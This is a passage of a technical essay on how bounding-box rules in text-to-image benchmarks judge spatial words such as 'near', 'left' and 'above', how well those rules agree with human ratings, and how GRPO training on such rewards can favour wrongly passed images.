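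But the same data show that the words have different limits. "Beside" fell outside the group. The study that found "near" and "next to" so similar could not measure distance, and the London descriptions and Latvian ratings both show that the two words differ in the distances they cover. People can substitute one word for another when the objects are close together and side by side, but not necessarily in other arrangements.

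Using one distance threshold for all three words is hardest to defend when a prompt uses two of them together. In "a cup next to a plate, with a spoon near them", the user probably chose different words to describe different distances. A rule with one threshold gives full marks even if the spoon is as close to the plate as the cup is, or closer.

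## Viewpoint, depth and function

Bounding boxes don't record which way an object faces, how far it is from the camera or what people use it for. Each of these can change whether people accept a spatial word, even if the boxes don't move.

### Whose left?

Suppose a chair faces the camera and the viewer sees a lamp next to it, on the left. For someone sitting in the chair, the lamp is on the right, so "to the right of the chair" is also a correct description. If the chair faces away from the camera, the lamp is on the left for both people.

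Whether one object is to the left of another depends on the frame of reference, the set of axes that fixes what counts as left, front or above. A viewer-centred frame takes its axes from the person looking at the scene, and an object-centred frame takes them from the reference object's own front, top and sides. An environment-centred frame relies on something fixed in the surroundings, such as gravity or compass directions. The benchmark rules for "left" compare horizontal positions in the picture, so they always use the viewer's frame. They can't use a chair's own frame, because its bounding box looks much the same from the front and from the back.

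A rule that compares horizontal positions in the image usually suits English prompts, since English speakers tend to use the viewer's frame unless someone specifies another. But *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* explains that languages differ in how they apply the viewer's axes to an object without a front, such as a ball. In English, something "in front of" a ball is on the viewer's side of it. Hausa speakers tend to keep the viewer's forward direction, so something in front of the ball is beyond it. Tamil speakers tend to rotate the axes 180 degrees, as if the ball were a person facing them. Front is then the same as in English, but left and right are swapped, so the rule would get "left" backwards.

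"Near" and "next to" don't name a direction, so the choice of reference frame matters less for them. "Beside" may be an exception if it refers to an object's side. When a car faces the camera, a person at the left edge of the picture is beside it. When the car is in profile, a person in the same place is at its bumper, and "in front of" or "behind" seems to describe the position better, even though the gap between the boxes can be identical in both pictures. This example rests on intuition.

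### Mixed frames

People sometimes use more than one frame of reference at once. Coventry, Prat-Sala and Richards (2001), in *The Interplay between Geometry and Function*, showed 35 students pictures such as a Viking with a shield above him. The shield stayed in the same place while the Viking stood upright, lay down or hung upside down. Relative to gravity, the shield is above the Viking in every picture, but in the upside-down Viking's own frame it is below him. Averaged over all such scenes, ratings for "above" fell from 6.5 out of 7 for upright figures to 6.2 for upside-down ones. Gravity evidently affects the ratings much more than the figure's own axes do, so a rule that ignores those axes loses little accuracy here.

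The viewing angle can matter more for "left" and "in front of". In *Situating Spatial Templates for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kelleher, Ross and colleagues (2010) asked 42 English speakers to rate descriptions of a small cylinder near a rectangular box, which they saw at an angle. Three positions of the cylinder were equally far off the ideal direction for "to the right", but their mean ratings ranged from 3.3 to 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Distance from the box didn't explain the differences. Kelleher and colleagues suggest that the oblique view distorts the spatial templates, though they didn't test the same layout from straight ahead. Ratings also varied between participants, with standard deviations of up to 1.9 points, possibly because they used different frames of reference.

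What the objects are doing can affect which reference frame people choose. In one scene from Carlson-Radvansky and Radvansky's (1996) *The Influence of Functional Relations on Spatial Term Selection*, a mail carrier with a letter stood to the left of a mailbox. As Coventry and colleagues describe it, people preferred the object-centred "in front of the mailbox" when he faced it as if to post the letter, but "to the left of the mailbox" when he had his back to it.

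### Which way the located object faces

The attentional vector sum model reduces the located object to a point, so it gives the same rating whichever way that object faces. Some linguists have also argued that the located object's shape and orientation are irrelevant to spatial language. In *Spatial Language and Converseness*, Burigo, Coventry and colleagues tested this in three experiments using ratings from 1 to 9.

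In the first, 20 students rated "in front of" and "behind" for pairs of identical animals in different colours, seen from the side. Suppose a blue dog stands in front of a yellow dog. If both face the same way, as in a queue, the yellow dog is also behind the blue one. If the blue dog turns to face the yellow dog, it is still in front of the yellow dog, but the yellow dog is no longer behind it. Burigo and colleagues say a description has converseness when the opposite description also holds, as it does in the queue, and they predicted that people would rate descriptions without it lower. The mean ratings were 8.0 with converseness and 6.4 without, although turning a dog round in profile barely changes its bounding box.

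The effect was smaller for vertical relations. In the second experiment, 25 students rated "above" and "below" for objects such as a cat and a pan. "The cat is above the pan" averaged about 6.8 when the cat was upright or turned away from the pan, and about 6.5 when the top of the cat pointed towards the pan. Rotated cats take longer to recognise, which might have lowered the ratings. The third experiment therefore used fruit and vegetables, such as carrots, which people recognise equally fast at any angle. Differences of about 0.3 points remained among its 27 students' ratings of the different orientations.

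The first experiment counts against another possible explanation, that people give higher ratings when objects seem to interact, because two animals face to face got lower ratings for "in front of" than two animals in a queue. Whatever the explanation, a developer could reduce this mismatch without knowing what the user wants, by adding software that estimates which way each dog faces.

### Can a vision-language model choose the frame?

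A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, could in principle take the chair's orientation into account. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* tested nine such models on computer-generated scenes. A basketball moved in 10-degree steps around a car, a chair or another object with a clear front, and a person in the scene provided a third possible viewpoint.

When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the models clearly favoured the camera's, and the other three showed no preference. GPT-4o was right in 78% of cases when asked for the camera's viewpoint, but every model did little better than chance when asked for the object's or the person's. In a test of 109 languages, GPT-4o applied the English convention to Tamil and Hausa. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. However, a reward based on one of the six models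 that favoured the camera's viewpoint would mostly have applied that viewpoint, as the box rule does, even for a prompt that asked for a lamp "on the chair's own left".

A program that detects the chair's orientation can locate both the chair's left and the viewer's left, but it can't determine which one the user means. If the prompt is ambiguous, the developer has to choose a default. A cautious developer could reward only pictures that are correct in both frames, but that would encourage the generator to draw chairs from behind, where the two frames agree.

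### Close together in the picture, far apart in the scene

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture, so objects several metres apart can appear side by side. Suppose two people, each 50 centimetres wide and 1.7 metres tall, stand 3 metres and 9 metres in front of a camera held at waist height. In a simple camera model, an object's width in pixels is its real width times a constant, the focal length, divided by its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the boxes are about 167 and 56 pixels wide. If the nearer person is in the middle of the picture and the box centres are 150 pixels apart, the gap between the boxes is only 39 pixels. The further person is 1.35 metres to the side and 6 metres behind, so the real distance is

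$$\sqrt{1.35^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.15 \text{ metres}.$$

A centre-distance rule with a threshold of 200 pixels accepts this picture as "next to". *NegT2IBench* accepts it as "near", because its limit for outlines of this size is about 87 pixels if the people fill their boxes. Dividing by object size doesn't help, since an object's size in the picture also depends on its distance from the camera.

Most viewers would probably say these two people aren't next to each other. The best-known rating experiments can't confirm this because, as Kelleher and colleagues point out, the standard models come from simplified, two-dimensional layouts.

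Depth also affects direction words. If a camera 1.5 metres above the floor points straight ahead, a ball on the floor 6 metres away appears higher in the picture than one 3 metres away. With the same focal length and balls 30 centimetres across, the centres are 225 pixels apart vertically. If the balls are in line with the camera, the rules in VISOR, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ all count the further ball as above the nearer one, although both are on the floor.

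### What depth estimation adds

A depth estimator is a neural network that predicts how far the surface at each pixel is from the camera. With the depth *Z* of an object and the focal length *f*, a program can turn the object's position in the picture, $(x, y)$, into a position in space:

$$X = \frac{(x-c_x)\,Z}{f}, \qquad Y = \frac{(y-c_y)\,Z}{f}.$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the picture. The program can then compare real distances, so it no longer counts the person 6 metres behind as a neighbour.

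A single picture doesn't fully determine these distances. If every length in a scene, including the distance to the camera, shrinks to a tenth, the picture stays the same, so a photograph of a doll's house can match one of a real house. An estimator has to infer a likely scale from familiar objects. A rule can avoid this problem by dividing the distance between objects by their size, with both measured in space. The two people are about 12 body widths apart, and so are two dolls in the same arrangement. But some estimators produce only relative depth, with an unknown offset as well as an unknown scale. Their output shows which person is further away, but not how many body widths separate them.

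An object's estimated depth also depends on which pixels are averaged. Much of a chair's bounding box may show the wall behind it, so the average depth inside the box can be too large. Averaging only the pixels inside the chair's outline reduces this error, but the estimator still measures only the surfaces that face the camera.

Distance is also harder to measure in generated pictures because no real camera took them. The program has to assume a focal length, and the generator may have drawn the table and the cup in perspectives that don't match. If so, the picture doesn't show a consistent scene, and even a better estimator can't find a true distance.

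Even with a perfect depth map, a rule can misjudge an image if the user is describing the picture rather than the scene. Someone who asks for "the moon next to a church tower" wants them side by side in the frame, although the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. Someone who asks for two people next to each other in a street probably does care about the distance between them. Better measurement can fix most depth errors in ordinary scenes, but a rule also needs a way to recognise prompts about composition.

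### What the objects are for

In another experiment, Coventry and colleagues asked 38 students to rate sentences from 1 to 7 for pictures of people protecting themselves with an umbrella, a shield, a visor or a hard hat. The protecting object was directly above the person, at 45 degrees or at 90 degrees. Rain or other falling objects were either absent, blocked by the protecting object or hitting the person. These are the mean ratings for two of the words, with "rain" standing for whatever was falling:

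| Scene | "Over", directly above | "Over", at 90 degrees | "Above", directly above | "Above", at 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Rain, person protected | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Rain, person not protected | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 1.7 |

Students rated an umbrella at 90 degrees that kept the person dry as a better example of "over" than one directly overhead that didn't. Position mattered far more for "above". The ratings for "over" were low throughout, perhaps because the students also rated "above" for the same pictures and found it a better choice.

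Containers produced a larger effect. When a bottle was directly above a glass, or a tap above a bucket, ratings for "over" averaged 5.0 if the contents landed in the container and 2.2 if they missed. Ratings for "above" averaged 6.0 and 5.6. In another experiment, the effect persisted when people sheltered under objects not designed for protection, such as a suitcase. A list of each object's normal use would therefore not be enough to predict the ratings.

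Function can also affect "above". *"What" Effects on "Where"* (Carlson-Radvansky, Covey and Lattanzi, 1999) reported two experiments, with different tasks, in which the reference object's function and its relationship to the other object influenced how people applied "above" and "below". The reference object's centre of mass alone did not explain their answers. A box rule would have difficulty with a toothbrush, because the useful place for a tube of toothpaste is above the bristles, but the centre of the toothbrush's box is on the handle. Researchers have since reproduced the effect by adapting the vector sum model to give more attention to the parts of an object that matter for its use.

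"In" and "on" also depend on how objects affect each other. A pear on top of a pile of pears can be "in" a bowl even though it is above the rim. The name of the reference object can matter too, as people are more likely to say "in" when an object is called a "dish" and "on" when the same object is called a "plate". For a generated picture, that name comes from the prompt, so the same bounding boxes may need different scores for different prompts.

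Software can measure some of these relations if it has a full three-dimensional scene. In *Investigating the Dimensions of Spatial Language*, Richard-Bollans, Gómez Álvarez and colleagues measured support between objects in virtual rooms. They removed the lower object, simulated how far the other object fell, and divided that distance by the removed object's height. In a small study, support averaged 0.72 for pairs that people described as "on", 0.40 for "in" and 0.41 over all the prepositions, so support alone didn't distinguish "in". The researchers used virtual rooms partly because such features are extremely difficult to extract from images.

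### Function and words for closeness

Most of the evidence for functional effects concerns words other than "near", "next to" and "beside". *Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers* argues that these effects are central to spatial language. It lists studies of "in", "on", "above", "over", "in front of", "behind" and "between", but only one of "near", a 2000 thesis by Ferenz.

According to Van der Zee and colleagues, Ferenz found that, at short distances, people rated "near" higher when the objects had a functional relation. Some of Ferenz's scenes varied the relation by turning the objects, so that a couch and a television faced either towards or away from each other. Van der Zee and colleagues compared related pairs, such as a pencil sharpener and a pencil, with unrelated ones, such as a matchbox and a pencil. They found no significant difference for English "near", but they averaged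 the ratings for short and long distances, so they could have missed an effect that occurs only at short distances. In their study, distance mattered far more than function.

Contrary to Ferenz's results, Zariņa and colleagues found that the Latvian words for "next to", "beside" and "near" fitted slightly better when the objects did not interact. In large scenes with a person close to an object, "next to" averaged 4.5 out of 5 if they interacted and 4.8 if they didn't. The study was small, and the interacting pairs were different objects from the non-interacting pairs, so something else about the photographs may explain the difference. The interacting pairs may also have scored lower because the Latvian word for "at" describes them better. Zariņa and colleagues tentatively consider it the default for objects that interact at close range. For example, saying that someone is "at the bus stop"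 rather than "next to" it also suggests that they are waiting for a bus.

A reward for "near" or "next to" can therefore probably leave out function in most scenes without losing much accuracy, but a reward for "over" can't. For a prompt such as "an umbrella over a man in the rain", a better measurement would have to include where the rain lands. A user could also use those words to ask for a comic picture of a man getting soaked under his umbrella, and no measurement of the picture would reveal that intent.

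## How well detector scores agree with human judgements

Several research groups have compared detector-based scores with people's judgements of the same generated pictures. The agreement ranges from fairly good to almost none. Most of the prompts use direction words, and none of the groups reports separate results for "near", "next to" or "beside", so the evidence about those words is only indirect.

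### Two thousand pictures and four rules

Rezaei and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of spatial rules. They produced 2,000 pictures by running 500 prompts through four generators. Three generators were ordinary, and the fourth was one of these, SDXL, steered towards arrangements that score highly on the researchers' own metric. Three volunteers labelled the pictures as missing an object, showing the objects in the wrong relation, or correct. They received no strict definition of a correct relation, so the labels should reflect how people ordinarily use the words. The prompts appear to come from VISOR's collection of direction prompts, so the study probably included no proximity words.

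The researchers compared the human labels with the rules from VISOR, T2I-CompBench and HRS-Bench (another benchmark for complex prompts), which all use the centres of boxes. They also tested their own score, which compares all the points of the two objects' outlines instead of their centres and is low when the objects overlap sideways. The new score had a Spearman correlation of 0.726 with the human labels, compared with 0.551 for VISOR, 0.437 for T2I-CompBench and 0.383 for HRS-Bench.

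The paper also reports precision and recall, but the two columns appear to be swapped. Precision is the share of pictures passed by a rule that people also accept, and recall is the share of pictures accepted by people that the rule also passes. As printed, VISOR has 87% precision and 62% recall, which would make it strict, but the text describes VISOR as too optimistic and T2I-CompBench as too restrictive.

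The numbers can settle this. With accuracy *a*, precision *p* and recall *r*, the share of all pictures that people accepted must be

$$\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{1-a}{\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{r}-2}.$$

Every rule scored the same pictures, so this share should be the same in every row. But the printed columns give 50% for VISOR, 20% for HRS-Bench, 13% for T2I-CompBench and 32% for the new score. Swapping the columns gives 36%, or about 713 pictures, in all four rows. The "specificity" column has a related mistake. Its values match the share of pictures failed by the rule that people also rejected. The table below uses the corrected values and counts the new score as a pass at 0.5 or above.

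| Rule | Pictures it passes | Accepted by people but failed by the rule | Rejected by people but passed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISOR | 991 | 96 | 374 |
| HRS-Bench | 402 | 423 | 112 |
| T2I-CompBench | 268 | 476 | 31 |
| New score | 633 | 151 | 71 |

VISOR and T2I-CompBench have similar accuracies, 76.5% and 74.7%, but they make opposite mistakes. People rejected more than a third of the pictures that VISOR passes. T2I-CompBench rarely passes a picture that people rejected, but it fails two thirds of the ones they accepted.

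These correlations might be lower for ordinary generators alone, because a quarter of the test pictures came from the steered generator and were unusually clear cases. On the researchers' larger set of prompts, that generator averaged 66% on the new score, while the other three averaged between 17% and 26%.

### The tree, the chair and the detector

The picture of the dog and the tree is one of VISOR's false passes. It would still pass if VISOR measured the centres of the objects' outlines instead of their boxes, because the dog's centre would be at 612 pixels, to the right of the tree's at about 600.

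In another picture, a chair stands below a television. The centres of their boxes are 275 pixels apart vertically and 5 pixels apart horizontally, but VISOR counts the chair as left of the television. T2I-CompBench++ would not, because it requires the horizontal offset to be larger than the vertical offset.

Such errors matter most when objects partly hide each other. In a group of SDXL images with more occlusion, VISOR's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.241 with human labels, compared with 0.582 for the new score.

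The new score also uses a different detector, so better detection might explain part of its advantage. Rezaei and colleagues checked how often each detector missed an object that people had labelled as present in 500 SDXL pictures. VISOR's detector missed 11% of these objects, and the new score's detector missed 5.8%. If VISOR's detector missed an object in 11% of the 713 good pictures, that would account for about 78 of VISOR's 96 false failures. But a missed object can't cause a false pass, because VISOR passes a picture only if the detector has drawn a box for both objects. Some of the 374 false passes may come from boxes drawn around the wrong thing. The rest are definition errors, which a detector with fewer misses would not remove.

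A smaller test varied the rule and the detector separately. On 100 SDXL pictures, a rule that compares box centres passed 43%, while the new score averaged 29% using outlines derived from the same detector. With two other detectors, it averaged 31% and 26%. Changing the rule therefore made a much bigger difference than changing the detector. However, nobody labelled these pictures for this test, and individual pictures can score differently even when the averages are similar.

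Rezaei and colleagues also describe a version of their measure for "close" and "far". When they used it to steer a generator towards "close", the average distance between the objects' centres fell from 102.5 to 90.7 pixels, but people did not judge whether the objects were close enough to fit any particular word.

### One metric, three results

Agreement between T2I-CompBench's rule and human judgements has been both higher and much lower in other studies. Huang and colleagues' own validation found a Spearman correlation with human judgements of 0.51 for two-dimensional relations and 0.43 for "in front of", "behind" and "hidden by", where the rule also uses estimated depth.

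The 25 prompts for two-dimensional relations were too few to show much about proximity words. If the seven phrases were equally common, each appeared in three or four prompts. Even the order of the generators was uncertain, since people rated Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures slightly higher than version 2's, while the detector rule put version 2 ahead.

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, used the human scores from this benchmark to compare 12 metrics, not including the detector rule. The best metric for two-dimensional relations was VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.53, almost the same as the detector rule's. For three-dimensional relations, the best metric's correlation was 0.43, which matched the detector rule's. Comparing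 results across the two papers seems fair for two-dimensional relations, since both groups tested CLIPScore, a measure of similarity between text and image, and got nearly the same correlation (0.35 and 0.37).

A model with no explicit geometric rule matched human judgements about as well as the rule did. Neither result shows whether the two methods fail on the same pictures.

The third result is far lower. Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, had four experts rate 100 pictures made from spatial prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The test included only objects that all the detectors could recognise. The Pearson correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.034 for T2I-CompBench++, 0.050 for GenEval and 0.262 for SANEval, the researchers' own benchmark. The experts agreed closely with each other (a coefficient of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), so disagreement among them doesn't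 explain the low correlations.

Newer generators may explain part of the difference. Pramanik and colleagues used models such as Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1, and the average spatial rating was 3.9 out of 5. When most pictures are good, the ratings vary less, which usually lowers correlations. A sample of 100 pictures also leaves each correlation uncertain by about ±0.2. The researchers rounded each picture's average rating to a whole number. Without rounding, SANEval's correlation over all five categories fell from 0.222 to 0.104.

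The scoring may also have gone wrong. On the larger benchmark, the SANEval and T2I-CompBench++ rankings of spatial pictures were weakly negatively correlated for all six generators (−0.20 to −0.24). Both compare the centres of boxes, so the correlations should be positive. One of the programs may not have worked as intended, or its detector may have failed to recognise many of the objects outside the smaller sample. The figure of 0.034 is therefore weak evidence against the rule itself.

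SANEval shows how strongly detection can affect a spatial score. Its software looks for synonyms of each object's name, so a box labelled "bird" can count as the albatross in the prompt. Without this step, the average spatial score fell from 0.40 to 0.10, although the geometric rule stayed the same.

The researchers also inspected 24,012 boxes by hand and found that 96.6% were correct, but SANEval's spatial scores for the six generators ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, while human scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Wrong boxes can hardly explain a gap this large. Objects that the detector missed or the rule itself could explain it, but the inspection tested neither because it covered only boxes that the detector returned.

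### An old detector and new generators

Agreement can also change over time. When Ghosh and colleagues released GenEval in 2023, it matched human judgement for 83% of pictures, and for 91% of those on which the annotators were unanimous. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the check with eight generators, some of them much newer. Three people judged each picture, which gave 23,226 judgements in total. These are some of the results for the original prompts:

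| Generator | Pictures GenEval passed | Pictures people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores were still close to human judgements for the two oldest generators, but it scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 percentage points lower than people did. It also ranked that model below Qwen-Image, whereas people rated it slightly higher. GenEval failed 24.6% of the Gemini pictures and people rejected only 6.9%, so people accepted at least 72% of the pictures that GenEval failed. A reward based on GenEval would therefore have penalised mostly good pictures from this model.

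The clearest examples of disagreement are detection errors. In one picture, a toothbrush floats above a bus, as the prompt requires, but GenEval's detector labels the toothbrush a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest this is because toothbrushes in the detector's training photographs tend to be in bathrooms or hands, while birds tend to be in the sky. As generators produce more varied pictures, their pictures resemble those photographs less.

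The researchers also describe a probable definition error. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the objects' bounding boxes overlap so much that GenEval would probably fail the picture, even with perfect detection.

GenEval's rule and detector both stayed the same while the gap between its scores and human judgements grew. The more likely cause is that newer generators' pictures are unfamiliar to the detector, though these generators may also draw more of the overlapping arrangements that the rule handles badly. We can't tell from the percentages which cause matters more, because they cover counts and colours as well as positions. In *EPIC* (2026), a later project on steering image generators, the language model GPT-5.5 re-examined pictures that GenEval had failed and accepted some in every category the paper describes, including position. This adds a little evidence about position,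 though the judgements are GPT-5.5's rather than people's.

The instructions given to human annotators also affect how well a rule seems to match their judgements. Kamath and colleagues told annotators to judge positions from the viewer's perspective and to count an object as above another if it was higher in the scene or just higher in the picture. These instructions remove some of the disagreements about viewpoint and depth that would arise in ordinary use. The volunteers in the study by Rezaei and colleagues had no such instructions, so the two studies measure agreement with somewhat different kinds of judgement.

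Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't necessarily prevent this drift. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore also agreed less well with human judgements of images from generators released after the model it relied on.

### What one correlation can hide

The correlation between human judgements and detector scores over all pictures depends partly on how often objects are missing. Suppose a third of 900 pictures lack an object, and both people and the rule reject them. The rule passes half of the other 600 at random, ignoring where the objects are. People also accept 300 of the 600, and 150 pictures are in both groups. The correlation over all 900 pictures is then 0.25. A third is a realistic share, since VISOR's detector found both objects in only about 66% of SDXL's pictures. Using only the pictures in which people see both objects would remove this effect.

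A high correlation can also hide a consistent mistake about one word. Suppose a benchmark has seven phrases with 100 pictures each, and people accept half the pictures for every phrase. The rule agrees with them perfectly on six phrases. For "near", it rejects all 50 pictures that people reject, but accepts only 10 of the 50 that they accept, the ones in which the objects almost touch.

| Pictures | Good ones failed | Bad ones passed | Correlation |
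|---|---|---|---|
| All 700 | 40 of 350 | 0 of 350 | 0.89 |
| The 100 for "near" | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.89 would be far higher than any in the published studies, yet the rule rejects four out of five good pictures of "near". Training on the rule would consistently push objects too close together for "near".

Errors about size can be even harder to see. If a fixed pixel threshold fails 40 good pictures of elephants and passes 40 bad pictures of mice, the total number of passes is the same as if it had judged them all correctly. False passes and false failures also cancel out in GenEval's percentages.

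A correlation over all prompts is also partly the wrong measure for GRPO training. GRPO compares each picture only with others for the same prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the score correctly ranks a picture of a cup above one of a giraffe. A developer needs to know whether the score ranks, say, eight pictures for the same cup-and-plate prompt as people would. Rezaei and colleagues had several generators draw the same prompts, so a developer could use their labels for a rough version of this check.

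### The missing study

A direct test of "near", "next to" and "beside" would need pictures that differ in known ways. For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took 820 photographs of household objects in sets of four. Within each set, only the relation between the objects changed, for example from a mug on a table to a mug under it. They kept the camera still and avoided ambiguous positions, and people chose the correct description for every photograph in a sample of 100. The missing test would need the same control, but it would have to include ambiguous positions, because those show where a word stops applying.

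A researcher could build the scenes in a 3D graphics program, as Platonov and colleagues did. A workable design might combine eight gaps, from touching to four object widths, with three pairs of objects: two small, two large, and one of each. Each of these 24 combinations would appear in three scenes: one with only the pair, one with a third object touching the far side of the reference object, and one with a rival landmark close to the located object. Another 12 scenes, added to these 72, could have an object of the same kind between the pair, at the four gaps wide enough to hold one.

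Each participant would judge only one word, because people who see both "near" and "next to" may exaggerate the difference between them. Participants would rate how well the word fits each scene, from 1 to 9, and separately say whether it applies at all. They would see some scenes twice, to check how consistent their answers are. If ratings of a scene typically differ from their average by about 2 points, 40 participants per word would give averages accurate to within roughly 0.6 points.

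The researcher would then run the actual reward code on the same pictures, with the threshold used in training. Running it once with the detector's boxes and once with exact boxes from the graphics program would separate detection errors from definition errors. Rendering each scene at two magnifications would also show whether the result depends on pixel count.

The results should appear separately for each word, size and type of surroundings, with different counts for false passes and false failures. Scenes that nearly everyone accepts or rejects matter most. A second set of pictures, generated by current models from ordinary prompts, would show how often each kind of mistake occurs in practice.

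If the study found that people stop accepting all three words at about the same distance in pixels, whatever the size of the objects, the shared threshold in T2I-CompBench++ would be a reasonable choice. The evidence from psychology makes that result unlikely.

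## What training does with the difference between rule and meaning

A rule that misjudges some pictures can still rank image generators correctly. Suppose a rule fails one in ten good pictures and passes one in ten bad ones. A generator that gets 60% of its pictures right then scores 58%, which is still higher than the 42% scored by a generator that gets 40% right.

Suppose a developer trains the weaker generator on this rule until every picture passes. Before training, 36% of its pictures were good and passed, 4% were good but failed, and 6% were bad but passed. If training makes both kinds of passing picture more common in the same proportion, about 86% of the new pictures are good, yet the generator scores 100%. A generator that was not trained on the rule and gets 95% of its pictures right scores only 86%, so it ranks below the trained one. The rule is as accurate as before on any given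 picture, but training has favored pictures that pass it, including bad ones.

### Why wrong passes survive

The assumption that both kinds grow in proportion comes from theory. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, the ideal result has a simple form, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write as

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

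Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the reference model draws picture *x*, $\tilde R(x)$ is the measured reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two pictures with the same measured reward keep the relative frequency they had under the reference model, whether or not a person would accept both.

He and colleagues call a measured reward hackable if some model that maximises it does worse at the true goal than the reference model. Almost any rule for a spatial word is hackable in this sense. One wrongly passed picture per prompt is enough, because a model that drew only those pictures would score perfectly. The formula suggests that this extreme is unlikely, since right and wrong passes get the same reward. The danger is greatest for hard prompts. If a generator draws the right arrangement 2% of the time and a wrong one that passes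 6% of the time, three quarters of its pictures will be wrong after ideal training.

The labels Rezaei and colleagues collected give a rough idea of the effect for direction words. People accepted 36% of those 2,000 pictures. The table shows what would happen if training kept only the pictures that pass, in their original proportions.

| Rule used for training | Pictures people would accept afterwards | Acceptable pictures that would disappear |
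|---|---|---|
| VISOR | 62% | 13% |
| T2I-CompBench | 88% | 67% |
| Rezaei and colleagues' own score | 89% | 21% |

The strictness of T2I-CompBench would therefore reduce variety more than correctness. These figures illustrate the effect but don't forecast it, because the pictures came from four generators, one of which was steered towards high values of the researchers' own score.

### How the push changes during training

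With a pass-or-fail reward, a picture's advantage in GRPO depends only on its verdict and on the share *p* of its group that passes:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

With five passes among eight pictures, each pass gets +0.77 and each failure gets −1.29, as in the earlier example. As the generator improves, each pass counts for less and each failure for more. With seven passes, the values are +0.38 and −2.65. In a group of 24, the size used for Flow-GRPO, a single failure alongside 23 passes gets −4.80.

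The remaining failures are also increasingly likely to be the rule's mistakes. For the rule that misjudges one picture in ten, good pictures make up 14% of the failures when 60% of the generator's pictures are good, and 84% when 98% are good. So late in training, the strongest push in a group will usually be against a picture that people would accept. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with graded rewards, which it calls advantage bias. On easy prompts, most pictures score so highly that good ones slightly below the group mean get negative advantages.

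A group provides no training signal when every picture in it passes. Such groups are common once a model is well trained. If 99% of its pictures pass, at least 79% of groups of 24 have no failures.

When objects are in the right order but too close together, T2I-R1's rule gives a higher reward if they overlap than if there is a small gap between them. GRPO also magnifies this quirk. Suppose all eight pictures in a group show a cup and a plate in the right order but too close together. Four have a small gap between the objects, and in the other four the boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.1. The pictures with a gap get a detector reward of 0.40 and an advantage of −1, while those with overlap get 0.46 and +1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the difference of 0.06 produces as strong a push as rewards of 0 and 1 would.

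If a picture that satisfies the rule completely replaces one of the overlapping pictures, it gets +2.62, the remaining overlapping ones get −0.20 and the ones with a gap get −0.51. Training then reinforces the correct layout but still discourages a small gap more than overlap. Jiang and colleagues average the detector reward with others, partly to stop the model from exploiting any single reward, and the other rewards may outweigh this difference.

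### What Flow-GRPO gained

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts built from GenEval's templates, and 7 of every 17 prompts concerned position. Images received partial credit for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, and the position score rose from 0.24 to 0.99, the largest gain in any category. Later methods have scored slightly higher overall, with *PromptRL* (2026) reaching 0.97.

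Liu and colleagues report very little reward hacking. They checked for it by generating pictures from DrawBench, a collection of varied prompts, and scoring them with four automatic metrics. Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive a picture is, DeQA measures distortion and damaged texture, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward predict human preferences. The team also trained a version without the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

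| Measure | Before training | Trained with the penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

Both trained models get the same GenEval score, although one draws visibly worse pictures. The penalty preserved quality but made training take longer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

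Their evidence on diversity is weaker because they compared example pictures and didn't report a diversity score. In the clearest collapse they describe, training on a model of human preferences without the penalty led different random starts to give nearly identical pictures.

Human labels confirm that the gain on direction words is real. Bhatnagar tested the public Flow-GRPO model on 398 new prompts. For 92% of the prompts that asked for a position, people judged a single picture from the trained model correct. With the untrained model, they found a correct picture among eight for only 52% of those prompts.

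Bhatnagar also found 20 prompts that the trained model solved and the untrained one missed in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved half of them. This fits the formula, in which training changes how often the model draws a given picture but can't add pictures that the reference model never draws.

### Short prompts and long ones

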